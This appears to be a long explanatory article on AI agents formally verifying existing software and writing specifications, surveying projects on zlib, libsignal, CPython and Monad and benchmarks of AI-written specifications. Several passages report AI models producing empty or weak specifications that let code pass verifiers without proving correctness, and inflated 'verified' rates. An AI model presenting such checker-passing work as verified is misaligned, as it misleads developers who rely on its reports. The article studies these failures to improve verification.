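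### What Claude's proofs cover

According to OpenNET, Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Trying to prove code correct is a good way to find such bugs because the cases where the proof fails are often cases the code mishandles.

Some of the theorems therefore hold for a patched library but not for the version people were using. The project also failed to prove some of its targets, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for those as well. The 123 libraries are only the successes, so that number alone doesn't give a success rate.

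The model is also limited to single-threaded RISC-V programs that use a fixed amount of memory and load no libraries at run time. Most of the theorems are about crashes. A decompressor that always returned an empty file would satisfy a no-crash theorem, unless its test included an assertion about the output.

OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows RFC 1950, the standard that defines the zlib format. This proof is about code that Linux already uses, whereas for lean-zip an agent first had to rewrite zlib in Lean.

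### From RISC-V to ordinary computers

Few people run these libraries on RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof about a complete run of an x86 Linux program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The work began in mid-September 2026, and Zellic published it on 30 October.

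The function `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, shows how much harder it is to verify x86 programs that use the C library glibc. Anthropic's RISC-V programs used a simpler library called musl, whose `strcmp` compiles to 14 instructions with 4 branches. On x86, glibc picks a version optimized for the processor, and the one Zellic had to verify has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. With this setup, a plain C program also executes about ten times as many different instructions before its own code starts.

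The theorem holds for one particular processor, and assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory and that nothing outside interferes with the program. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up. Leip describes a research preview with a handful of proofs, which show that proving x86 code is feasible but not yet that the method works on hundreds of libraries.

### Proving that Signal keeps messages secret

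A stronger result came in November. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of libsignal, the Rust library behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs are about machine code for 64-bit ARM processors, the kind in most phones.

A person first worked with one agent to write the specification. Other agents then searched for proofs without human help, and Lean's kernel checked the results against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The company's shorter announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), mentions "over three million". The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines describing the processor and the security properties, which people have to trust.

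One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read older messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that the conversation becomes private again some time after a theft. The researchers used two kinds of proof:

- A symbolic proof treats encryption as perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. Chaudhuri and colleagues used this kind to show that the first exchange of keys stays secret from a future attacker with a quantum computer.
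- A computational proof allows the attacker to guess, and shows that the chance of success is tiny if the underlying encryption methods are as strong as people believe. These proofs covered attackers with ordinary computers.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and covered a small command-line program linked with libsignal, which sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. It didn't cover all of libsignal and left out key generation, which is a significant gap because predictable keys would make the rest of the protocol useless.

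To check the specification, the researchers put two old bugs back into test versions of the program and proved that each version violated one of the security theorems. The theorems were therefore at least strong enough to rule out those bugs. This answers much of the complaint that machine-code proofs only show that programs don't crash.

### Translating Rust into Lean

An agent can avoid most of the detail of machine code by working from the source code. Aeneas, a tool by Son Ho of Microsoft, translates Rust into Lean functions, and the agent proves theorems about those functions. Developers still compile and ship the original Rust.

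Rust programs change data in place, but data in Lean never change. Aeneas works around this difficulty by having the Lean function return the new value. A Rust function that adds one to `x` in place becomes a Lean function that takes `x` and returns `x + 1`.

Functions that return a reference are harder. This one takes references to two numbers and returns one of them, which the caller may then change:

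```rust
fn choose<'a>(b: bool, x: &'a mut u32, y: &'a mut u32)
    -> &'a mut u32 {
    if b { x } else { y }
}
```

(The `'a` marks tell Rust's compiler how long the references stay valid.) Slightly simplified, the Lean version is:

```lean
def choose (b : Bool) (x y : U32) :
    Result (U32 × (U32 → U32 × U32)) :=
  if b then ok (x, fun z => (z, y))
  else ok (y, fun z => (x, z))
```

It returns the chosen number and a second function, which takes the number's final value and returns the resulting values of `x` and `y`. Suppose `x` is 3, `y` is 8 and `b` is true. The caller gets 3 and changes it to 4. The second function then takes 4 and returns (4, 8), so `x` is now 4 and `y` is still 8.

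This is correct only because Rust's ownership rules keep `x` and `y` separate. In C, the same translation would be wrong whenever the two pointers were equal.

`Result` is there because Rust code can fail, for example by overflowing or reading past the end of an array. Proving that a function always returns `ok` shows that it never fails in this way.

Aeneas works on safe Rust. Somebody has to describe `unsafe` code by hand, and the proofs hold only if those descriptions are correct. The proofs also depend on the translator and the Rust compiler being correct.

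### SymCrypt and Signal Shot

Microsoft uses Aeneas to verify SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, and de Moura lists this project among the leading examples of software verification in Lean. SymCrypt was mostly in C, so Microsoft has been rewriting algorithms in Rust before proving them correct. An approach meant for existing code can therefore still require a change of language, though Rust is much closer to C in speed and style than Lean is.

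Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers announced Signal Shot, a public project, in April 2026. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean* that it aims to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation. The plan was to translate the Rust with Aeneas and have AI help with the proofs. In *Software Verification in Lean* (2026), Cryspen, a company that verifies cryptographic software, calls the project a challenge to the community and says that it and the Aeneas team intend to contribute.

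Seven months later, DeepMind's agents had proved some of Signal's main security properties without translating any Rust. This suggests that a readable translation matters less to AI agents than it did to people. Signal Shot is still useful, since DeepMind's proof covers one small program. A proof about the Rust source could also apply to every phone and computer that runs Signal, provided the compiler is right.

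Cryptography is a natural first use because its functions are short and published standards define what they should compute. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes a similar pipeline that applies Aeneas and another translator, hax, to libraries for Ethereum.

Larger programs may be harder to verify. In slides from June 2026, Lean's developers warned that generating proof obligations inside a proof assistant "has not scaled so far". Asymptotic's complete success on VeriContest is evidence that short programs are no longer a problem, but few of those programs were close to the size of libsignal.

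The Lean-based tools that de Moura describes translate Python, Java and JavaScript into a common language and send the proof obligations to an SMT solver. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) translated C into Clight, one of CompCert's intermediate languages. AI agents then proved 22 theorems in Rocq about liblzma, a widely used decompression library, while people kept control of the specifications. One function, `lzma_decode`, took 1,595 agent sessions. The work also exposed undefined behaviour when the input is empty.

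liblzma is also a good example of what a source-level proof can miss. In 2024, an attacker hid a backdoor in its release files, and the build process added the malicious code to the compiled library. A proof about the decoder's source code would have held just as well with the backdoor in place. A proof about the compiled library would have had to deal with the extra code, though a no-crash theorem might still have allowed it.

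### Annotating Rust and Python

Agents can also write the specification and invariants directly in the source code. Verus does this for a subset of Rust, and Nagini does it for a subset of Python. Here is the contract for a Python version of `Largest` in Nagini:

```python
def largest(a: List[int]) -> int:
    Requires(list_pred(a) and len(a) > 0)
    Ensures(list_pred(a))
    Ensures(Forall(int, lambda k:
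        Implies(0 <= k and k < len(a), a[k] <= Result())))
```

The last two lines mean that no element exceeds the result. A full contract would also require the result to be in the list. `list_pred(a)` is a permission to use the list, as in separation logic. The caller passes it to the function and gets it back when the function returns, so nothing else can change the list during the call.

The type `List[int]` lets Nagini assume that `>` compares integers, which deals with the earlier problem that `>` can mean anything in Python. But Python ignores these types when a program runs, so if unverified code passes in a list of something else, the function will still run and the proof no longer applies. Nagini also has to reject programs that use Python's more dynamic features, such as replacing a method while the program is running.

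Within those limits, the result is normal Python that other Python code can call directly, unlike much of the Python that Dafny generates. Models may be able to write such annotations. Willison (2025) cites a March 2025 JetBrains study that found promising results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Dafny, Nagini and Verus.

The subset matters more for old code than for new code, because an agent can write a new program within it from the start, but existing code often has to be changed first. Tegmark (2026) shows both options for dalek, a Rust library that libsignal depends on. One version has Verus specifications and proofs next to the code, and the other is an Aeneas translation for people who prefer to write the proofs in Lean.

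To write a new program in Anthropic's project, Claude used Verus instead of proving the machine code. The program is an interpreter for part of Python, written in Rust, and OpenNET reports a proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. CPython has no official formal semantics, so the project also ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases.

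### Proving a model and testing the program

The fourth approach relies mainly on such comparisons to link the proof to the program. Amazon uses this approach for Cedar, its language for writing access rules. Cedar's developers wrote a model of it in Lean and proved properties of the model, for example that a request is always denied if any applicable rule forbids it. The production code is a separate Rust program without a proof. The developers send random requests to both, and whenever the answers differ, one of the two has a bug.

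As with refinement, the model can be simple and the Rust program fast, but testing gives less certainty than a proof. If the model and the program disagree on a fraction p of random inputs, the chance that n tests all agree is (1 − p)^n. For p = 3/n, that is about 5%. So after 30,000 tests without a difference, we can be 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than 1 random input in 10,000. This offers little protection if an attacker chooses the inputs. A million random tests would almost certainly miss a bug that appears for only one 64-bit number.

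Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 build a model of this kind for CPython itself, by copying its functions into Lean line by line. One of them calculates how many numbers are in a Python range. When the step is positive and the range isn't empty, the C code returns

```
1 + (hi - 1 - lo) / step
```

in unsigned 64-bit arithmetic. For the range from −5 up to but not including 0, `hi - 1` is 0 − 1, which wraps around to 2^64 − 1. As an unsigned number, −5 is 2^64 − 5. The difference is 4, so the function correctly returns 5. But if the agent had used Lean's natural numbers, where 0 − 1 is 0, the copy would have returned 1. The agent's copy does wrap around, and a test on this range would have caught the mistake if it hadn't.

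Each copy had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before the agents tried to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, or about 16% of CPython. They took 613,318 lines of Lean. The project led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

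### Cherny's experiment

An AI can also write the model and the proofs without any systematic check that the model matches the program. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions.

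Some people replied that verification now took only a prompt, and others that nobody knew what such proofs verified. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, call the second group "half right" in *The proof is in the spec*. They accept that the bugs were real and that this approach is an excellent way to find more, but they object to treating the proofs as evidence that the SDK is correct.

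In the notation used for compilers, a full proof needs two steps:

behaviours(program) ⊆ behaviours(model) ⊆ Spec

A proof about a model of a program establishes that the model meets its specification, but not that the model matches the program. If the model leaves out an error path that exists in the program, the proof checker cannot detect the omission.

Mistakes in the model matter much less for finding bugs than for ruling them out. If a mistake causes a false alarm, an engineer will find out when the bug doesn't occur in the real program. But if a mistake hides a bug, the proof succeeds, so nobody has a reason to look for the bug.

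AI models do make such mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which Claude had to write a specification of how the database etcd implements Raft, a protocol that lets several computers agree. Claude more or less reproduced the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. A specification of another system, ZooKeeper, kept both votes when a server voted for one candidate and then for another, whereas the real code keeps only the latest. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the code.

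They recommend using a mechanical translator like Aeneas where possible, partly because fixing one of its rules corrects every translation that uses the rule. Otherwise, developers can at least compare the model with the program on random inputs, as Cedar's developers do. Neither method was necessary for Cherny's bugs, but one would be necessary to support a claim that the SDK has no more of them.

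### How the four compare with a verifiable language

| Approach | Proof size | Speed | Existing code | Trusted base, besides the specification and checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | Largest, 30 to 40 lines per line of C in *SafeJIT* | Unchanged | Works in any language | Models of the processor and operating system |
| Translation | Smaller, because types and variables survive | Unchanged | Mostly safe Rust, some C | Translator and compiler |
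| Annotations | Often small, because a solver fills in steps | Usually unchanged | Needs edits to fit the subset | Verifier, solver and compiler |
| Separate model | Depends on how simple the model is | Unchanged | Works in any language | The match between model and program, and the compiler |
| Verifiable language | Often small, about 5 lines per line of code in CompCert | Often slower, unless agents prove a faster version | Needs a rewrite | Compiler and runtime |

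The proof sizes are only a rough guide, since the projects proved different things. Nobody reads these proofs, so their size now matters only because longer proofs take more work to find and check.

Agents that prove existing code can also make it faster. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that an agent from the company Harmonic fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

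For existing software, these results remove most of the reason to rewrite a program just to verify it. But when an agent writes new software, it can choose a language and a design that keep the proof short. A proof about machine code has to recover facts that the programmer knew and the compiler discarded, such as which parts of memory belong to which array.

Machine-code proofs are also harder to keep up to date. A new compiler version can change most of a program's instructions even if the source code hasn't changed. Agents can reuse much of the old proof, and *SafeJIT* limits the repairs by compiling each code generator as a separate function, so that a change mostly affects one function's proof. That may be good enough for a compression library that changes a few times a year, but a company that releases a new version every day would have to repair and recheck its proofs daily.

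## What does it cost to specify what a program should do?

The checker needs a specification whether an agent writes new code in Dafny or proves old machine code correct. Agents now do most of the proving, so more of the human effort goes into deciding what to prove. Even sorting a list takes some care to specify.

### Four clauses for a sorting function

Suppose a program must sort records by a whole-number key. The obvious postcondition is that the keys in the output never decrease. But Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that a program can satisfy it by ignoring its input and returning an empty list, because nothing in an empty list is out of order.

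The specification should require the output to be a permutation of the input, in which each record appears as many times as it does in the input. If it required only the right length, the program could return three invented records with key 0 when the input keys are 2, 1, 2. Requiring the same set of records would still let the program drop duplicates.

For a list of plain integers, these two clauses allow only one output. Two sorted lists with the same elements must both start with the smallest one, and the same argument applies to the rest of each list.

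Records can share a key, though. If the input is (2, Ann), (1, Bob), (2, Cy), Bob comes first, but Ann and Cy could follow in either order. A stable sort keeps records with equal keys in their original order, so Ann must come before Cy. People rely on this when they sort purchases by date and then by customer, and expect each customer's purchases to stay in date order.

A very slow program could still satisfy all of this, so the last clause limits the number of comparisons. Here is the whole specification in Dafny:

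```dafny
datatype Rec = Rec(key: int, name: string)

function WithKey(s: seq<Rec>, k: int): seq<Rec> {
  if |s| == 0 then []
  else if s[0].key == k then [s[0]] + WithKey(s[1..], k)
  else WithKey(s[1..], k)
}

function CeilLog2(n: nat): nat {
  if n <= 1 then 0 else 1 + CeilLog2((n + 1) / 2)
}

method Sort(a: seq<Rec>) returns (r: seq<Rec>, ghost c: nat)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i].key <= r[j].key
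  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
  ensures forall k :: WithKey(r, k) == WithKey(a, k)
  ensures c <= |a| * CeilLog2(|a|)
```

`WithKey` picks out the records with a given key, and `c` is a ghost variable that counts comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts each half of a list and then merges the halves, stays within the limit. Let L be log₂ n, rounded up. Halving a list reduces L by one, so if the limit holds for both halves, sorting them takes at most n(L − 1) comparisons. Merging takes at most n − 1 more, which keeps the total below nL.

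| Clause | Lines | What it rules out | Extra proof work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 1 | Keys out of order | An invariant about the part sorted so far |
| Permutation | 1 | Lost, invented or duplicated records | An invariant that accounts for every record, even one that the program has temporarily taken out |
| Stable | 6 | Swapping records with equal keys, as ordinary quicksort can | Lemmas about `WithKey` when the program splits and joins lists |
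| Time limit | 4 | Insertion sort and bubble sort on long lists | A count for every helper method, and arithmetic about logarithms |

The stability clause makes the permutation clause redundant. Every record has exactly one key, so if the lists for every key match, the program can't have lost or added a record. Someone might keep the permutation clause anyway because it is easier to read.

The time limit is the weakest clause because the method sets `c` itself. A method that never increased `c` would pass. To rule this out, a reviewer has to read the code or make sure that every comparison goes through a helper that adds one to `c`. The clause also doesn't count time spent copying records.

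The specification comes to 12 lines, leaving aside the record type and the method's first line. A merge sort might take 20.

### What the round-trip theorem leaves out

lean-zip's main theorem, that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, would also hold for this pair of functions:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data
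```

A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy the round-trip property, which says that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. lean-zip does compress data, and *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* notes that lean-zip's proofs also cover individual stages such as checksums, but neither follows from the round-trip property.

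The round trip also involves only files that lean-zip made. To exchange files with other programs, its compressor has to write files that they can read, and its decompressor has to read files that they write. Each requirement needs its own theorem, and both theorems need a formal description of the file format, here a function called `formatDecode`:

```
for all data:           formatDecode(compress(data)) = data
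for every valid file f: decompress(f) = formatDecode(f)
```

If `formatDecode` returns data only for valid files, these two theorems imply the round-trip property. But someone has to translate the format's written standard into `formatDecode` and check the translation.

The specification also needs a separate statement about output size, but it can't require every output to be smaller than its input. There are 2^n strings of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so at least two inputs would share an output and the decompressor couldn't recover both. A theorem can limit how much a file grows in the worst case, but how much a typical file shrinks has to be measured with benchmarks because it depends on what typical files look like.

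ImperialViolet's theorem about the Zstandard decoding table is much more detailed but has a similar gap. Each row of the table is a state of the decoder. The theorem establishes the table's size and the number of rows for each symbol. It also establishes that every row leads only to valid states and that, for each symbol in use, exactly one of its rows leads to any given state. Shuffling the rows would preserve all four properties, but a decoder with a shuffled table would misread standard files. The theorem also applies only when the function returns a table, so a function that rejected every input would satisfy it. Comparing the function's results with the three sample outputs in the standard would reveal both faults.

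### Which programs have short specifications?

A specification can be much shorter than the code when a correct answer is easier to recognise than to produce. For example, the theorems about a compressor don't get longer when its algorithm gets more sophisticated. CompCert's theorem likewise stays the same however many optimizations the compiler has, although anyone relying on it must also trust the definitions of C and assembly. Many cryptographic functions also have short specifications, but a claim that a whole protocol is secure is longer because it has to describe what an attacker can do. Dalal writes in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that auditing such a claim can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean.

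| System | Specification lines | Code lines | What the first count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 4,900 | 8,700 | The abstract specification |
| CompCert | About 4,200 | About 5,900 | Definitions of all its languages |
| 60 C programs checked with VeriFast, on average | 81 | 43 | Contracts, loop invariants, lemmas and other annotations |

The last row comes from *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026). VeriFast is a verifier based on separation logic, and most of those 81 lines help it find the proof. One function, which adds a value to the end of a linked list, has 16 lines of code and 34 lines to help with the proof. Its two-line contract requires that the input be a list without cycles and guarantees the same of the output. The contract is short partly because it doesn't require the value to be added, so a function that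 returned the list unchanged would satisfy it.

For business rules, the specification is often as long as the program. Suppose a shop charges £5 for delivery, nothing for orders over £50, and £12 to islands whatever the total. A full specification has to repeat every case, so a proof mostly shows that two copies of the same rules agree. A general property such as "adding an item never raises the delivery charge" is shorter and would catch some mistakes, but it would become false if the shop added a surcharge for heavy parcels.

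Qualities that people judge may have no settled definition. Category Labs, which is verifying parts of the Monad blockchain, encountered this problem with a rule about fees. Monad accepts transactions before it has everyone's latest balance, so each account normally keeps 10 MON, the network's currency, in reserve. The engineers proved that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. A network that accepted no transactions would also satisfy this rule, and Monad's check did cancel some transactions unnecessarily.

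Category Labs describes user-friendliness as hard to define formally. After an internal review found the problem, its engineers thought of a property that defines part of user-friendliness: the check should cancel a transaction only if letting it through could leave some later transaction unable to pay.

### Is a reference model easier?

A reference model, like the slow version of FibFib, replaces logical clauses with ordinary code. For sorting, the model could be a short insertion sort, and the specification would be a single line requiring the program to produce the same output as the model. Users can also run the model on a few examples to see whether they like the results.

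But somebody still has to check that the reference insertion sort is right, and proving it would require the same clauses about order and permutation. The model may also require too much. Insertion sort is stable, so a correct quicksort would fail even if nobody cared about the order of equal keys. A reference compressor would be worse, because every byte of output would have to match and no later version could compress better. The right model for compression is a reference decompressor, like `formatDecode`, so the compressor can still be improved. For the delivery charges, the reference model would just repeat the program.

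In practice, people mix the two styles. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts write Rocq specifications for the 164 HumanEval exercises. About 40% of the specifications used recursive functions that Rocq can run. When the researchers banned such functions, the specifications became longer and harder to read, and an AI prover succeeded less often.

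### What people spend

Those 164 specifications took several person-weeks. If "several" means four, each specification took about an hour, for an exercise that most programmers could solve in a few minutes.

At the cryptography company Succinct, Dalal used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to check 30 pages of new arguments about VEIL, a method for hiding private data in cryptographic proofs. Formalizing a paper often takes experts ten times as long as writing it, but here people spent only one or two times as long. Most of that time went into definitions and theorem statements, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. Claude wrote the proofs largely by itself.

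Claude's code for the definitions worked but was hard to read, which is a problem when a person has to read every line. It couldn't find a good way to define an "interactive protocol", so people designed that definition themselves. It also made errors that were easy to miss, such as changing the order of "for every" and "there exists". That changes the claim, just as "every lock has a key that opens it" doesn't mean that one key opens every lock. Another error gave attackers less information than a real attacker would have, so the theorem would have covered only weak attacks.

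Dalal recommends writing this part by hand and using AI only for the proofs. Even so, checking Claude's definitions was much easier than checking every argument in the paper, and the work exposed a mistake in one of the paper's claims.

Category Labs reports that specifications are much quicker to produce than proofs. This and Succinct's finding can both be true, despite their apparent conflict, because Succinct counted human hours, while Category Labs mostly counted the days that agents spend on a proof with little supervision.

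A specification can also be useful before anyone proves it. Monad had a bug that crashed a node on its test network. In repeated trials, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't find it from the C++ code and the design document. When the engineers gave it a formal specification of the function and asked for a counterexample, it found the bug. The engineers have also seen agents spend days trying to prove a false statement, then refute it immediately when asked to. This supports the earlier advice to test a theorem before trying to prove it.

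### When the requirements change

Changing a function's contract affects both the proof that the function meets it and the proofs of the code that calls the function.

| Change to the contract | The function's own proof | Proofs of its callers |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee more | Needs more work | Still valid |
| Guarantee less | Still valid | May fail |
| Accept more inputs | Needs more work | Still valid |
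| Accept fewer inputs | Still valid | May fail |

The length of a change to a specification is a poor predictor of the work it requires. Adding the stability clause for a verified merge sort means proving one more property, but for a verified quicksort it means finding a different algorithm, because ordinary quicksort isn't stable.

Such changes used to take a lot of work. Re-verifying seL4 after one change took a person-year. Agents have greatly reduced this work. When Category Labs considered letting users set their own reserve, GPT-5.2 changed the formal model and proved again, with almost no help, that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. The original proof had taken a person four weeks in July 2025. The engineers' written design for the new feature had a bug, which GPT-5.2 found when they asked it to look for a counterexample.

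Later they found a better design, with definitions and proofs less than half as long. They haven't adopted it, partly because they thought of it after the security audits for Monad's launch. An agent can redo the proof, but the audits would presumably need people again. People also have to review any change to the specification. Dalal instructed Claude never to change a definition or theorem statement without permission.

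### Can AI write the specification?

Researchers need a way to tell good AI-written specifications from bad ones. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what can go wrong using the example of a function that returns the first position of a number in a sorted array, or −1 if the number isn't there.

| Mistake in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| It accepts unsorted arrays | Binary search fails to verify |
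| It rejects arrays with repeated numbers | The proof doesn't cover some valid inputs |
| It doesn't allow the answer −1 | Correct code fails to verify |
| It accepts any position of the number | Wrong code passes |

People usually notice the first and third mistakes, because a correct program won't verify. The second and fourth are more dangerous because the proof succeeds despite the mistake.

The benchmark has 581 problems from Codeforces. Agents write a Verus specification for each, with a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes. The evaluator tests whether the specification accepts valid inputs and correct outputs and rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the tests come from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that competitors designed to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. The three open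 models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%.

These failures often occur on problems the model can solve in code. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification and found that it had solved 153 of them in Python. Many of its specifications were too weak, since its score would have risen to 76.6% without the tests that check whether a specification rejects what it should.

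On VeriContest, where models get a single attempt, Xie and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct specifications for 22.6% of the problems. The 77.8% result comes from different problems and grading, but much of the gap is probably due to letting the model run Verus, read the errors and try again. All these models are older than Opus 5.5, which proved nearly everything in VeriContest, so current models may also write correct specifications more often.

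Yang and colleagues got much lower scores on the HumanEval exercises, from 1.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.0% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A specification passes their evaluation, called COINS, if an AI prover can prove that it accepts every correct example and fails to prove that it accepts any of ten wrong ones. There are about 756 correct examples per exercise, and a good specification fails if the prover misses even one of those proofs. With the experts' specifications, the same prover completed the proofs for all the correct examples in only 30.5% of the exercises. So 28.0% is close to the highest score this test could have shown, and it reflects the prover's limits more than the quality of Gemini's specifications.

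*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined programs for which models had written the code's contract as well as the proof. Of the 7,081 that Verus accepted and that were suitable for further checks, only 42.3% passed all three: a check for meaningless clauses, a set of tests, and a comparison with a reference contract. Some of the others may have been correct, because the comparison also fails when the solver can't find a proof. About 24% had a more definite fault, such as a failed test. Most of the models were older, such as GPT-4o.

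The reference contracts weren't reliable either. The researchers flagged 61 of the 762 as suspicious, and reviewers judged that 36 of those probably had defects. One reference contract, for finding the smallest element of an array, didn't require the result to be in the array, a clause that `Largest` also needs. Eleven contracts by five different models included that clause and were marked down for it in the comparison.

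Fuller specifications can also make the rest of the task harder, because they leave more to prove. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested models on 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python that require a model to verify its code against its own specification. A benchmark of this kind that counted only successful proofs would reward specifications that omit parts of the request.

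### Checking that the specification matches the intent

A user's new request, unlike a benchmark problem, has no answer key to check a specification against. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains that no tool can fully check a specification against what the user meant, because only the user knows what they meant. Many users can't read logic, so they can't check the formal specification directly either.

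Asking another model to compare the request with the specification helps, but when GPT-5.3 Codex checked 191 of its own specifications that Agarwal and colleagues' tests had shown to be wrong, it approved 49. A model that has just read "remove the first element" may misread a contract that removes the last element as matching the request.

Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, tries to avoid this bias in two steps. One model translates the specification into English without seeing the request. A second model then compares the translation with the English request without seeing the specification. The researchers tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, some with deliberate errors. The average of its success rates on correct and faulty pairs was 88% to 93%, 4 to 6 points higher than for a single model with the same instructions.

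Suppose 100 of 1,000 Dafny contracts are wrong. At the rates in this test, claimcheck would miss five or six of them and raise about 75 false alarms. Most of its advantage came from approving more of the correct specifications, and in Lean it missed more of the faulty ones than the single model did. In a related test, the benefit nearly disappeared with the strongest judge, so better models may not need the extra step.

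Other tools help people to check for themselves:

- Dalal had Claude build a page with the paper's English theorems next to the Lean versions, and found most of the errors in the definitions only after that.
- *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) proposes a formal language close enough to English that users can simply read it.
- *FlowCheck* (2026) limits specifications of web apps to things users can see, such as buttons and where information goes, and displays them inside the app.
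- *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) discusses drawing formulas about the order of events as timelines.

It is hard to say how well ordinary users would do with these. In a study for *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. But the students had all taken courses on the specification language, and rating a specification is easier than finding its mistakes. Even experts can disagree about what a request means. When Fan and colleagues compared AI-written contracts with English descriptions, the reviewers' judgments conflicted more than 275 times because the English was ambiguous.

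Concrete examples may be the easiest aid for someone who can't read logic. Anyone can see that sorting 2, 1, 2 shouldn't produce an empty list, so a tool could show users a few surprising outputs that the specification allows. But the right examples are hard to find. Wang and colleagues made small changes to contracts that they had proved equivalent to the references, then ran their tests again. The tests caught 88.5% of the changes they were designed to detect. In one case they missed the removal of the condition N > 0, because every invalid input in the tests also broke another rule.

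## How can code pass the checker and still be wrong?

Code that passes can still be wrong if its specification is too weak, if its proof relies on a false assumption, or if the checker has a bug. Weak specifications seem to have caused most of the trouble with AI-written code so far.

### Three questions about a verified program

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single "verified" rate mixes up the answers to three questions:

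1. Did the checker accept the program?
2. Does the proof refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

Dafny accepts this version of the largest-element function:

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The method has no postcondition, so Dafny doesn't check whether its result is correct. Dafny still checks for errors such as out-of-bounds array accesses and endless loops, but this method has none.

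The pipelines in the study keep the specification in a separate file, usually as a predicate, which is a function that returns true or false. To answer the second question, the researchers wrote a quick automatic check that looks for at least one postcondition naming a predicate or function from that file. The method above fails this check, but the next one passes:

```dafny
predicate IsLargest(a: array<int>, m: int) {
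  m >= 0
}

method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures IsLargest(a, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Despite its name, `IsLargest` is true of any non-negative number. The method returns 0 for [3, 7, 5], yet its proof is valid. To match the request, the predicate must include both conditions from the original `Largest`, and Dafny then rejects `m := 0`.

### Accepted proofs with nothing to prove

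Vempaty and colleagues applied their check to Li and colleagues' pipeline, which writes Dafny and delivers Python. They rebuilt the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each problem from three sets of Python exercises.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
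| Accepted programs with a postcondition that names a defined predicate or function | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The model was probably copying the example in its prompt, which has a method with no postcondition, followed by `expect` statements that compare the method's output with sample answers. Dafny assumes during verification that these comparisons succeed, and only tests them when the program runs. So for most of these programs, passing verification showed little more than that the code wouldn't crash or run forever.

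On HumanEval, 92.6% of all attempts still passed the ordinary tests, so the audit casts doubt on the proofs rather than the code. Programs with a postcondition passed less often than those without one (80.2% against 94.2%), but only 86 programs had one, and the model may have written postconditions mainly for harder problems.

Vempaty and colleagues stress that a missing reference doesn't prove that a specification is empty. Their check would pass a predicate that is always true, but it would fail the original `Largest`, which spells out its conditions in the `ensures` lines instead of naming a predicate. The share of HumanEval programs that had a meaningful postcondition may therefore be higher than 1.9%, but it can't be above 5.3%.

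### Verified programs that fail tests

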